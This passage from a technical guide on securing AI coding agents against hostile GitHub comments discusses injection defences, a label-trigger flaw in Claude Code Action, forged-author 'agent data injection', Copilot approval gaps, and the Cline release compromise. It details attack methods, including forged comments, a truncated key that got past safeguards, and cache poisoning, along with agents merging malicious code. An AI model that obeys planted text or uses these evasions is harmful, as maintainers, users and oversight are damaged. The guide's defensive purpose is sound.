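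In the FIDES results, many of the banking failures came from tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. Addressing review comments is the same kind of task. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, including ones that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but a coding agent commits the text it writes as code, so an attack that only altered the text of an edit could add the stranger's package.

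The 2026 follow-up has a similar gap. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a set of simulated websites, where attackers had planted instructions in GitLab issues. The attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases, depending on the model, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. But the legitimate tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never needed to read the planted text. The maintainer's agent has to learn something from the comments to do its job.

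### Which design leaves the stranger what

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and describe six narrower designs. Applied to a review thread, they would leave a stranger with these kinds of influence:

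| Design | How it would work here | What the stranger could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed operations and never sees the results | The choice of operation, if the stranger's comment is the request |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before reading any comments | The content used in those steps, such as the wording of a reply |
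| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each comment alone and gives a restricted answer | The answer about the stranger's own comment |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles comments only by reference | The values the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute, as in CaMeL | The planner writes a program before any comment is read | The values the program computes with |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the request once the model has turned it into, say, a search | The choice of search |

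In a case study of a coding agent, the researchers consider asking the user to confirm risky actions. An agent under an attacker's control could get around this by adding code that needs a malicious package and leaving the user to install the package when the build fails. In the safest design they consider, the agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code and documentation, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. This makes the agent less useful because it can't read explanations or examples.

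### Turning a comment into a record

A project can treat review comments in much the same way. Suppose the maintainer's pull request changes 16 functions. For each outsider's comment, a quarantined model fills in three fields, and software rejects any value that isn't on the list:

| Field | Allowed values | Stranger's comment | Triage collaborator's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Bug, feature, question, other | Feature | Bug |
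| Function | One of the 16 | The file parser | The size check |
| Needs a new package | Yes, no | Yes | No |

The coding agent sees the record, not the comment. The stranger may be able to steer the quarantined model, so the safest assumption is that they can choose every field. That allows 4 × 16 × 2 = 128 possible records, or seven bits of influence. None of them can name a package or contain an instruction to run a command.

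The record of the triage collaborator's comment keeps nearly everything the agent needs. It identifies the size check as a possible bug, and the agent can find the off-by-one error itself by reading that function in the maintainer's code. If a stranger submitted the same record about a correct function, the agent would waste time inspecting it and might make an unnecessary change. Fifty comments could make it inspect every function several times, so the project should limit how many records it accepts from each account.

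The agent learns from the stranger's request only that somebody wants a parser feature that needs a new package, not which file format or package. Adding a field for the package name would make the record more useful, but would also make the attack possible again. A 30-character limit would make it hard to include a command, but most package names would fit. Even a field for the file format could allow the attack if the agent searched for a package and the stranger's was the only one that supported that format.

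Records therefore work best for reports about existing code, which the agent can check itself. The agent should not act on a record containing a request for something new. The software can instead show the maintainer the original comment so that she can decide whether to endorse it.

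## Tying an approval to one request and one author

When a maintainer endorses a comment, she approves specific words by a specific person. The agent starts afterwards, and its software has to find those words again. If somebody has changed the conversation in the meantime, the agent may carry out someone else's request on her authority.

To preserve an approver's decision, the software has to check her permission and also identify the event by which she approved, the exact text she saw, and the account that actually wrote it. It can get any of the last three wrong even when the permission check works correctly.

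### A label applied twice

Claude Code Action can start when someone puts a chosen label on an issue, a setup covered by a tutorial in OCDevel's June 2026 podcast notes. Before such a run gets tools for editing and pushing, the action checks that the account that triggered it has write access. It also leaves out any comment created or edited after the trigger. According to a commit message in the action's repository, *Claude Code Action*, this cutoff is meant to stop people from injecting text by editing a comment once a run has begun.

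CodeAnt AI found that in version 1.0.185 the two checks could refer to different events. For the permission check, the action used the account named in GitHub's original notice. For the cutoff, it searched the issue's history for every event in which someone had applied a label of that name, and took the time of the newest. It didn't check who had applied the label. A collaborator with the Triage role could exploit this as follows:

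| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already contains a task that the maintainer wrote |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the label, which authorises a run |
| 10:02 | The triage collaborator posts a comment |
| 10:03 | The triage collaborator removes the label and applies it again |

If the maintainer's run searches the history after 10:03, it takes 10:03 as its starting time. The comment from 10:02 then appears older than the run, so the action adds it to the context. The collaborator's relabelling moves the cutoff for the maintainer's run, even though it can't start a run itself.

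CodeAnt AI compared this sequence with four others that each changed one relevant condition:

| Case | Permission check | Cutoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the collaborator applies the label | Refused | None | No run |
| Only the maintainer applies it | Passed | 10:01 | Comment left out |
| The collaborator then applies a different label | Passed | 10:01 | Comment left out |
| The collaborator then reapplies the same label | Passed | 10:03 | Comment read, file committed and pushed |
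| The same, but the action requires the two accounts to match | Passed | 10:01 | Comment left out |

The maintainer's task told the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from its context into a file, then commit and push the file. The collaborator's comment supplied only a value and contained no hostile instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands would have found nothing. A model that never obeyed planted instructions would also have written the value, because the maintainer had asked for it.

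The researchers ran the action's released code against simulated responses from GitHub. They then tested the commit and push with a local repository and a local stand-in for the model. Each case gave the same result in three consecutive runs. These tests are strong evidence of the error in the software, but they don't show how often an attacker would succeed on GitHub itself.

The attack works only if the project starts the agent when someone labels an issue and gives the job a token that can push. The attacker needs the Triage role and must reapply the label before the run searches the history, and has more time to do so if the job waits in a queue. The maintainer's task must also depend on something in the comments. A request to reformat one file would probably produce the same result whatever the attacker wrote.

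Anthropic validated the report on 13 August 2026. No fixed version had been confirmed by 24 August, when CodeAnt AI's account ends, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced one since. Sood lists pull request 1592, about deriving trigger times for issue and pull-request events, but doesn't describe it as a fix, and its title could equally describe the change that introduced the search. A project that uses label triggers should therefore assume that newer versions have the flaw until Anthropic confirms otherwise.

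In the meantime, CodeAnt AI recommends triggers that take both the authorisation and its time from the same notice. A new comment that mentions the agent is one such trigger. Projects that keep the label should review who can apply it and prevent automation from deploying the agent's commits before someone has read them.

### Comments that forge their author

In CodeAnt AI's attack, GitHub and the action both correctly identified the comment's author. A model can also receive a comment legitimately but attribute it to the wrong author.

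Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* how a commenter can cause this mistake. When an agent fetches a conversation, GitHub's tools return each comment as a set of fields. GitHub fills in the author's name and role, while the commenter controls only the body. Quotation marks, brackets or line breaks separate the fields.

The attacker writes a comment whose body imitates the end of one comment and the start of another, with a maintainer's name in the fake author field. An ordinary program would still parse this as a single comment by the attacker, but the model may read it as two, one apparently from the maintainer.

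Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection and distinguish it from the more familiar kind of prompt injection. Suppose a model receives instructions I, trusted data T such as authors' names, and untrusted data U such as the bodies of comments. The attacker adds text A to U. The two attacks succeed if the model behaves roughly as though it had received this:

| Attack | Actual input | Input the model behaves as though it had |
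|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | I, T, U + A | I + A, T, U |
| Agent data injection | I, T, U + A | I, T + A, U |

In an agent data injection attack, the agent keeps working on the user's task but has false information about whose words it is reading. Marking the operator's instructions more clearly doesn't help, because the attacker isn't imitating those instructions.

Escaping, the usual remedy in databases, does not work reliably for models either. Software can escape a quotation mark in a visitor's text, which marks it as an ordinary character, and the database will then never treat it as the end of a field. Models follow this rule less exactly. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forgeries that used escaped quotation marks succeeded in 41.8% of attempts. Forgeries that used dollar signs instead, which have no such role in the format, succeeded in 38.8%.

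### What the forged comments achieved

The researchers demonstrated the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a maintainer suggested in an issue. The agents normally check the author and refuse a command from a stranger, but with the forged comment in the thread, they ran the attacker's command. Claude Code installed a package that the attacker had named. The stranger in the example could use the same method to make the package request look like the maintainer's.

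A related attack forges the agent's own history. The attacker opens a pull request whose description imitates the record of a tool call, as though the agent had already fetched the changes and received harmless code. All three agents were vulnerable. Claude Code approved the pull request based on the fake code in the description, then merged the actual changes, which contained malicious code.

These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but Choi and colleagues don't report a success rate for each coding agent. They measured rates on models alone, by asking questions such as who wrote the first comment. The table gives the results for JSON, a common format for tool output. Of the 112 JSON test cases, 57 were based on GitHub issues and comments, and the rest on emails, calendars and other records.

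| Model | No defence | Random field names | Punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Removing punctuation worked against the forgeries but also damaged legitimate text. The models' accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. The loss could be worse for a coding agent, since review comments often contain code and file paths.

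The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 tools and tested it on 108 forged-data attacks in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Without added defences, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 conventional instruction injections. A project could therefore test its agent against injected instructions, see almost no failures, and remain exposed to forged authors.

| Defence | How it works | Successful forged-data attacks |
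|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | A second model checks that actions fit the user's task | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans before it reads untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Field names include a string the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A quarantined model reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
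| CaMeL with normal tracking | Software also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Policies limit what the agent may pass to its tools | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | Tracking extends to indirect influence | 0.0% |

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% without defences. Normal tracking did worse than its design should have allowed, because CaMeL's code lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug.

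Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But misreading damaged structure has no obvious connection to obedience, so training a model to refuse planted instructions may do little to fix it.

### Why the confirmation prompt didn't help

All three coding agents ask for permission by default before they run a shell command. In the demonstration, Claude Code misread the thread and displayed the installation command with a note that the maintainer had suggested the package. The user was supposed to catch this error, but the note presented it as a reason the command was safe.

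The approval prompt for the merge gave the command and the pull request's number, but nothing about the code. Choi and colleagues conclude that a user would probably approve such requests. They don't report a test with users, so the proportion who would notice something wrong is unknown. A user who opened the issue on GitHub could see that the supposed maintainer's comment was part of someone else's comment, but the user had asked the agent to read the issue so that they wouldn't have to.

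Adding another model as a reviewer barely improved the information people received. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases and gave unrelated reasons in the rest. Someone who checked one of those unrelated reasons, found it baseless and approved the action would have let the attack through.

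### Changes between reading and running

Even if the software has the right event and author, the text may differ from what the maintainer approved. In the example, suppose the maintainer last loaded the page at 9:50, the stranger commented at 9:58, and the maintainer started the agent at 10:01. A correct cutoff at 10:01 admits the stranger's comment, because the cutoff depends on when the maintainer made her request. The software has no record of when she last read the conversation.

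Edits create the same gap. If the past contributor rewrites the redesign proposal at 9:58, the cutoff admits the new version, although the maintainer considered the old one. If someone edits a comment after 10:01, Claude Code Action leaves out the whole comment instead of restoring its earlier wording. The agent may therefore miss the faulty size check if the triage collaborator corrects a typo at 10:02.

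The maintainer may also approve a comment without having seen all of it, since the page omits hidden text that the agent can receive. Visible text can mislead the agent too. GitHub's page puts each comment in its own box under the real author's name, so the maintainer can see that a forged comment inside the stranger's box came from the stranger. The agent receives the thread without the boxes, so it may mistake the same text for a separate comment from the maintainer.

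### Binding the approval

The simplest remedy is for the software to take the account, the time and any triggering comment from the notice that started the run, and use them until the run ends. CodeAnt AI recommends also carrying an unchangeable event identifier where GitHub supplies one. If the software has to search the history, it should accept only an event by the same account that occurred no later than the original notice arrived. Matching the account alone is not enough, because one maintainer can apply the same label twice. Even the right event establishes only when the maintainer approved, and the stranger's comment from 9:58 would remain in the context.

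To exclude that comment, the software has to freeze the text she saw. It can save a copy of the conversation when it displays it to her, and record three things for each comment she selects: the comment's identifier, its author's account, and a hash of the raw text. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes, for practical purposes, whenever the text does. The run then admits a comment only if

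(identifier, author, hash of the current text) ∈ the approved list.

A comment that a stranger adds after the approval isn't on the approved list, and an edited comment no longer matches its hash. Instead of rejecting an edited comment, the agent can work from the saved copy, so that a corrected typo doesn't remove a useful report. The record must be stored where neither commenters nor the agent can change it. The project must also remove any tool that lets the agent fetch the live conversation, since the agent could otherwise read the unapproved version.

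A hash covers only the text of the comment. If the maintainer approves the stranger's request for a package, the stranger can publish a malicious version the next day without changing the comment. To prevent this, the maintainer would need to approve an exact version of the package, with its own hash. If the comment's text includes a forged author, hashing the text doesn't remove the forgery.

Software outside the model should check a comment's author against GitHub's records before the comment enters the context, as integrity filtering does. But a comment that passes the filter can still include text made to look like someone else's comment. For example, the triage collaborator's comment passes the filter at `approved` and could contain a fake request from the maintainer.

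Random field names make such an imitation harder, because the attacker can't reproduce the string chosen for that run. They don't work for unstructured formats such as Markdown. In AgentDojo, the attacks that still succeeded against them mostly added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as transactions to add up. "Address the review comments" is a task of this kind, so the 28.7% figure is probably a better guide to it than the near-zero results for single questions.

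A stronger arrangement gives each comment to the model in a separate call and has ordinary software attach the comment's real author to the answer. If a stranger's comment includes text made to look like a second comment from someone else, the software still attributes all of it to the stranger. The model can still misreport what a comment asks for, and once a planner reads several answers together, the software again has to keep track of which author each answer belongs to.

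The approver should see the raw text the agent will receive, with hidden parts made visible, along with the author from GitHub's records and the exact command or change under consideration. If the approval prompt includes an explanation written by the model, it should be labeled as the model's. Showing these details would have exposed the forged comment in the Claude Code demonstration to an attentive user. It gives less protection in a thread of 80 comments, where few people will read the raw text of each one.

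Finally, the run should stop if the software can't establish a unique match, for example because two label events fit the original notice or a comment lacks an edit time. Choosing the newest candidate caused the flaw in Claude Code Action. However, stopping lets a triage collaborator block runs by repeatedly reapplying the label, and lets an author block one by editing an approved comment. It also doesn't prevent runs based on a clear match to text that the maintainer should never have approved.

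A small project can get much of this protection without building an approval system. The maintainer can write the whole request in one new comment, such as a request to rename the function, add a test for empty files, and correct the off-by-one error in the size check. The event, the wording and the author all come from GitHub's notice of that comment if the software gives the agent only the text in the notice and no tool for reading the rest of the thread. The stranger's comment and the proposed redesign then stay out of the agent's context. The maintainer has to restate the collaborator's report in her own words, which takes her a minute and may lose some detail. She might paste a long technical report instead, but should then read what she has pasted, because the agent will receive it as hers.

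## Limiting what the agent may push, approve and merge

Suppose the maintainer pastes a long report into her request without reading to the end, and its last paragraph asks for the stranger's package. None of the earlier checks stops it, because her account passes the gate and the text arrives as her own words. The harm then depends on what the run can do, which a project can decide in advance without predicting what anyone will write.

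### Five powers

An agent's "write access", often described as one permission, usually combines several powers. In a project's own workflow, for example, the token permission `contents: write` is enough both to push a commit and to merge a pull request. The table separates five powers. The workspace is the temporary copy of the repository on the machine where the agent runs.

| Power | What a steered agent could do with it | What controls it |
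|---|---|---|
| Editing files in a workspace | Run the stranger's package while testing; read credentials on the machine | The agent's tools, sandbox and firewall, and the secrets the job receives |
| Pushing to a branch | Put the package in the organisation's repository, where colleagues may download and run it | `contents: write`; branch rules that restrict updates |
| Starting workflows | Run the changed code with the project's secrets | A hold on runs until a person approves them; `actions: write` for starting them directly |
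| Approving | Supply the review that the project requires | `pull-requests: write`, and the setting that lets workflows approve pull requests |
| Merging or releasing | Change the default branch, or ship the package to users | `contents: write` and the branch's merge rules; publishing credentials |

The token permission doesn't distinguish one branch from another, so limits on particular branches have to come from branch rules. GitHub groups these rules into rulesets, which an administrator applies to chosen branches. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a ruleset can block direct pushes and require approvals and passing tests before a merge.

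Write access can also let an agent get around those rules. Any person or program with write permission can set the result of any status check, such as a required test, so a steered agent might be able to mark its own work as passing. A project can prevent this by accepting the result only from a particular app. If a reviewer who is blocking a merge is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss that review, unless the project restricts who may do so.

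Microsoft observed an attack on a bot that had only some of these powers. The bot resolved issues in a fork of a large documentation project, and could search files, read them and open a pull request. Someone filed an issue, which required no write access, that looked like a feature request and gave the bot a precise series of steps. The bot added invisible malicious HTML to a page and opened a pull request with the change. If a person or an automated process had merged it, the documentation site would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which attacks worked.

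### Copilot's limits

When someone mentions Copilot on an existing GitHub pull request, Copilot's cloud agent can push to that pull request's branch. For other tasks, GitHub creates a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, and the agent can push only there. It can't run `git push` or other Git commands itself; it can only request a simple push. It also can't mark its own draft pull requests as ready for review, and a person has to approve and merge them.

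Workflows need a separate limit because Copilot commits to the organisation's own repository, where a workflow triggered by `pull_request` normally gets the project's secrets. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub says it treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

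A maintainer who clicks that button just to find out whether the tests pass also runs the stranger's package with access to whatever secrets the test workflow holds. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells people to inspect the changes first, especially any to workflow files. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement to get faster feedback, which is reasonable only if the workflows hold nothing worth stealing.

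Copilot also checks new dependencies against GitHub's Advisory Database, which lists known malware and vulnerabilities. The check would catch the stranger's package only if somebody had already reported it.

Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026. The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. A commit shaped by a stranger's text would carry the same "Verified" mark, with the maintainer as co-author.

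Copilot's ability to sign commits also removed one reason for weakening the rules. In November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* announced that administrators could exempt Copilot from selected rulesets. Copilot couldn't sign commits then, and GitHub disabled it in any repository with a rule it couldn't follow. The exemption covers a whole ruleset, so exempting Copilot from a signing rule also exempted it from any other restrictions in the same ruleset. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) confirms that the agent now works where signing is required. Projects that exempted it for that reason should remove the exemption.

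### When the person who asked also approves

Many projects require someone other than a pull request's author to approve it, so that nobody can change the default branch alone. Suppose the project requires one approval, and a colleague with the Write role reads the maintainer's pull request and asks Copilot to support the stranger's file format. Copilot adds the package and pushes it to the maintainer's branch. The colleague then approves the pull request.

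In this example, the maintainer created the pull request and Copilot only changed it. GitHub's documentation excludes a requester's approval in a slightly different case. In May 2026, it said that if you ask Copilot to create a pull request, your approval of it won't count. By September, it said that your approval of "a Copilot pull request" won't count. GitHub's instructions for having Copilot change an existing pull request don't mention approvals.

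The colleague has write access and isn't the author, so his approval appears to count. He could then merge the pull request himself, including code that he requested and nobody else has reviewed. The maintainer might notice the new commit before he merges it, but no rule requires her to check.

The gap probably dates from March 2026. When Copilot began working on people's pull requests in October 2025, it opened a second pull request on top of the first, and the original stayed untouched until its owner merged the second (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) announced that Copilot would instead change the original directly. People can still ask for a separate pull request in their comment, but GitHub describes this as a request in ordinary language, so a project can't rely on every colleague to make it.

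A branch rule can require approval from someone other than the last person to push, but the colleague who instructed Copilot can still give that approval, because Copilot made the last push.

An unofficial copy of GitHub's July 2025 documentation, *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, explains how this rule treated requesters. With the rule on, a pull request that Copilot had created needed one more approval than usual after its final push. The person who had started the pull request couldn't give any of the approvals, but someone else who had requested the latest change could. Under that version, the colleague's approval would have counted but wouldn't have been enough on its own. The passage is weak evidence of what happens now, because it predates Copilot's work on pull requests created by people and the 2026 versions leave it out.

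| Rule on the default branch | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| One approval | The colleague's approval appears to be enough |
| New commits dismiss earlier approvals | He can't approve first and have the package added later, but he can approve afterwards |
| Approval by someone other than the last to push | Unclear, because Copilot pushed |
| Approval by a named team | Closes the gap only if he isn't on the team |
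| Two approvals, and new commits dismiss earlier ones | A third person has to approve the final changes |

The last rule closes the gap. In general, let A be the people who have approved the current changes, O the person who opened the pull request, and R the people who asked an agent to change it. The project wants at least one approver who is neither:

A \ ({O} ∪ R) ≠ ∅

GitHub already prevents the person who opened the pull request from counting as an approver. Requiring one more approval than the number of other people who have asked Copilot for changes therefore guarantees at least one approver who hasn't instructed it. If one colleague has asked for changes, for example, the pull request needs two approvals. A project that finds this too strict could write its own required check, which reads the co-authors of Copilot's commits and looks for an approver who isn't among them. The rule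 that requires this check should accept it only from the app that runs it.

The second approval also has to come from a person. Copilot code review, a separate feature from the cloud agent, can now approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), its approval counts towards the required number if an administrator turns this on. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits dismiss it. GitHub doesn't say in the announcement whether the approval counts on changes that Copilot's own cloud agent wrote. If it does, the colleague could request the package from one Copilot feature and get the second approval from another. A project that requires two approvals in order to involve another person should leave this setting off. GitHub lists Copilot's approvals in the same part of the reviewers sidebar as most of the human approvals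 that count, so a quick glance there isn't enough to tell who approved.

The same problem is worse for a project that runs its own agent with a job token, because GitHub has no record of who made the request and so cannot exclude that person. Counting approvals works there too.

### A separate job for writing

GitHub can limit Copilot because it runs the agent. A project that runs its own can get similar protection by never giving the agent a credential that can write. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system with the integrity filter, is built this way. GitHub's *Under the hood* starts from the assumption that an agent will try to change things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. A run goes through these stages:

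1. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment on the machine. It can read from GitHub through a separate server but can't write to it.
2. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a request, and the software stores it. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.
3. The agent finishes and exits.
4. Ordinary software with no model in it checks the stored requests. It allows only the kinds of operation the project has listed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.
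5. A separate job with permission to write carries out the requests that remain.

By the time any job can write, the agent has stopped. It can't see that a request failed and try another way.

Requiring approval for an agent's changes doesn't always prevent unapproved ones. In July 2026 GitHub introduced approvals for the changes agents make to issues, such as new labels. GitHub (2026) warned that these are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it. The test for any approval step is whether the agent holds a credential that lets it make the change without approval.

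The design also keeps secrets away from the agent. A proxy holds the model provider's key and forwards the agent's requests, while another container holds the GitHub credentials. A firewall restricts other connections. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off, since a coding agent needs compilers and the project's other tools. It therefore lets the agent read the machine's files but not change them, and covers selected folders with empty ones.

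Safe outputs limit what kinds of change an agent can make and how many, but they can't check whether a change is a good idea. A pull request that adds the stranger's package would pass, because it is a permitted operation, falls within the limit and contains no secrets. The attack on the documentation bot could have got through in the same way. Under this design, the agent proposes a change instead of pushing it, and somebody still has to read the proposal.

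### Credentials that work outside the branch

Branch rules limit which changes GitHub accepts on a branch, but they don't stop an attacker from copying a credential out of a run and using it elsewhere. Two cases from 2026 show how this can happen even when the agent isn't allowed to push.

In June, Microsoft described a flaw in Claude Code Action. If people without write access could start the action, Anthropic had it run shell commands in a sandbox with secrets removed from their environment. But the tool for reading files ran in the main process, outside the sandbox. Linux makes a process's environment readable as a file, so the agent could use this tool to read the Anthropic API key and any other credentials in the main process's environment.

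Microsoft's researchers planted instructions in a test repository. The instructions presented the task as a compliance review and told the model to leave off the first few characters of the key it found. The shortened key no longer looked like a key, so it got past both the model's safeguards against revealing credentials and GitHub's scanner. An attacker could collect it from a public comment or the run's log and put the missing characters back.

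The researchers reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by making the file-reading tool refuse to open certain sensitive system files. This blocks the route Microsoft found, but a list of forbidden files protects only against routes somebody has thought of. RyotaK had already found a way for an agent to read credentials from its own process, and Guan had found variables in processes next to Copilot's. Keeping the key in a proxy doesn't require anyone to list every route.

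Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which says that a workflow should never combine all three of the following:

- it processes untrusted text
- it has access to secrets or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that addresses review comments has the first by definition and needs the third to deliver its work. Under this rule, it shouldn't have access to secrets.

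### The Cline release

The second case ended with an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent for editors and command lines. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The job token could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code.

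Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found a route from that workflow to Cline's releases. He published it as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*. Cline's own account comes from Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*. Together they describe this route:

1. An attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package. The workflow pastes the title into the prompt.
2. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the machine.
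3. That code fills the repository's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. Past 10 GB, GitHub deletes older entries to make room.
4. The code saves altered files under the names that the nightly release workflow looks for.
5. The nightly workflow loads those files and runs the attacker's code, now with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

The third and fourth steps work because any workflow on the default branch can write to the branch's cache, even if its token can only read the repository. The nightly credentials could also publish the main product, because the two extension marketplaces tie credentials to a publisher, not to a single extension, and because the nightly and production releases of the command-line version shared a package on the npm registry.

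Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. He didn't run the whole attack on Cline. What happened there took just over eight weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache |
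| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they have working credentials, and he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |

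The release was available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and in an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for. Rizwan reports that the program file was unchanged. The editor extensions, which Khan said had over five million installs, weren't affected. An attacker with the same token could have shipped malware to everyone who updated the command-line version.

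Nobody has shown publicly that the thief got the token through an issue. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious path but says he can't be sure. Cline's account explains how the theft could have happened but doesn't identify the issue that caused it. The signs of cache tampering do fit Khan's explanation.

Cline found no unauthorised commit in its repository and told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. But once somebody held a token that npm would accept directly, they could publish without a commit or an approval. Of the five powers, the issue agent officially had only a workspace, but that was enough to reach a release. Rizwan concludes that giving such an agent a shell is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

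Cline removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials that npm issues to a specific workflow. It now tests that revoked credentials have stopped working, because in February it had relied on a management page that listed no active tokens. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package, so that the credentials for nightly releases can't publish the main package.

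### Minimal permissions for the example repository

The example project's issue labeller has a shell it doesn't need, which gives it much the same weakness as Cline's. The project can fix this, and limit its other two agents, by splitting each agent's work into two jobs, one that runs the model and one that writes.

| Workflow | Job with the model | Job that writes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Edits a copy of the code and runs tests; read-only token | Pushes one set of edits to the pull request's branch and posts one reply; `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write` |
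| Issue labeller | Reads one issue and picks a label; no shell; read-only token | Applies a label from a fixed list that excludes approval labels; `issues: write` |
| Security reviewer | Reads the changes; no shell; read-only token | Posts one comment, never an approval; `pull-requests: write` |

The jobs that use a model reach it through a proxy that holds the key, and they have no other secrets. The writing jobs don't use a model or run the project's code. The coding agent's writing job also rejects edits to workflow files and agent configuration files. On a private repository, a push rule could block changes to those files for everyone, but GitHub doesn't offer that rule for public repositories.

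The test suite runs whatever code somebody proposes, so it should get a read-only token and no secrets, even though it doesn't use a model. This applies to branches inside the repository too. Releases should run in a separate workflow that a maintainer starts, with short-lived credentials, no agent and no cache shared with other workflows.

The default branch then needs four rules:

- Changes arrive only through pull requests with two approvals, and new commits dismiss earlier approvals.
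- A named team must approve changes to workflow files, agent configuration files and the list of packages the library depends on. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that can do this.
- Required test results count only if they come from the expected app.
- No agent may bypass the rules, and Copilot's approvals stay off.

The second rule makes the stranger's package much harder to miss. Whatever text led the agent to add it, the package must appear in the dependency list, and someone on the team must approve that line.

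If only two people can approve changes, the project can't get two approvals from people other than the opener. Instead, the gate can compare the requester's account with the opener's and let only the person who opened a pull request ask the agent to change it. The requester is then always the opener, whose approval never counts, so one approval from the other person is enough. The colleague in the example would have to ask the maintainer to pass on his request.

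A maintainer working alone has nobody else to approve her changes. She can still withhold publishing credentials from every agent and start each release herself, after reading what has changed since the last one. This review gives her a second chance to notice a package she merged by mistake.

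## Testing whether the boundary holds

A limit that looks right in a workflow file can still fail when the agent runs. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, attacked the repositories in which three vendors develop their own agents. In Google's repository, he used the settings Google recommends for untrusted input. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), the software failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured. A project can look for such failures by attacking a copy of its own repository.

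### A test on a disposable copy

1. Build the copy. Create a new repository under a separate organisation, with the same files and workflows. Somebody has to recreate the settings by hand, including the job token's permissions and the branch rules. If the original is public, the copy should be too, because GitHub treats outsiders differently on private repositories. Replace every secret with a fake value that contains a random string. The model key has to be real, so give it a low spending limit.

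2. Create an account for each role. The example project needs a maintainer, a triage collaborator, a past contributor and a stranger, plus a GitHub App, since an app once got past Claude Code Action's check.

3. Choose harmless markers. A marker is an action that proves the attack worked without doing damage. It should need the same power as the real harm. To test whether the stranger can get a package added, for example, the tester can publish an empty package and ask for that.

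4. Run the agent in pairs, once with the outsider's text and once without it, and keep everything else the same. If the marker appears only with the text, the text probably caused it. Also have the maintainer request the marker herself. If the agent can't produce it even then, a clean result may only mean that the workflow is broken.

5. Check the repository, not the agent's account of what it did. Look at commits, branches, tags, labels, approvals and comments through GitHub's API, and search the logs for the fake secrets.

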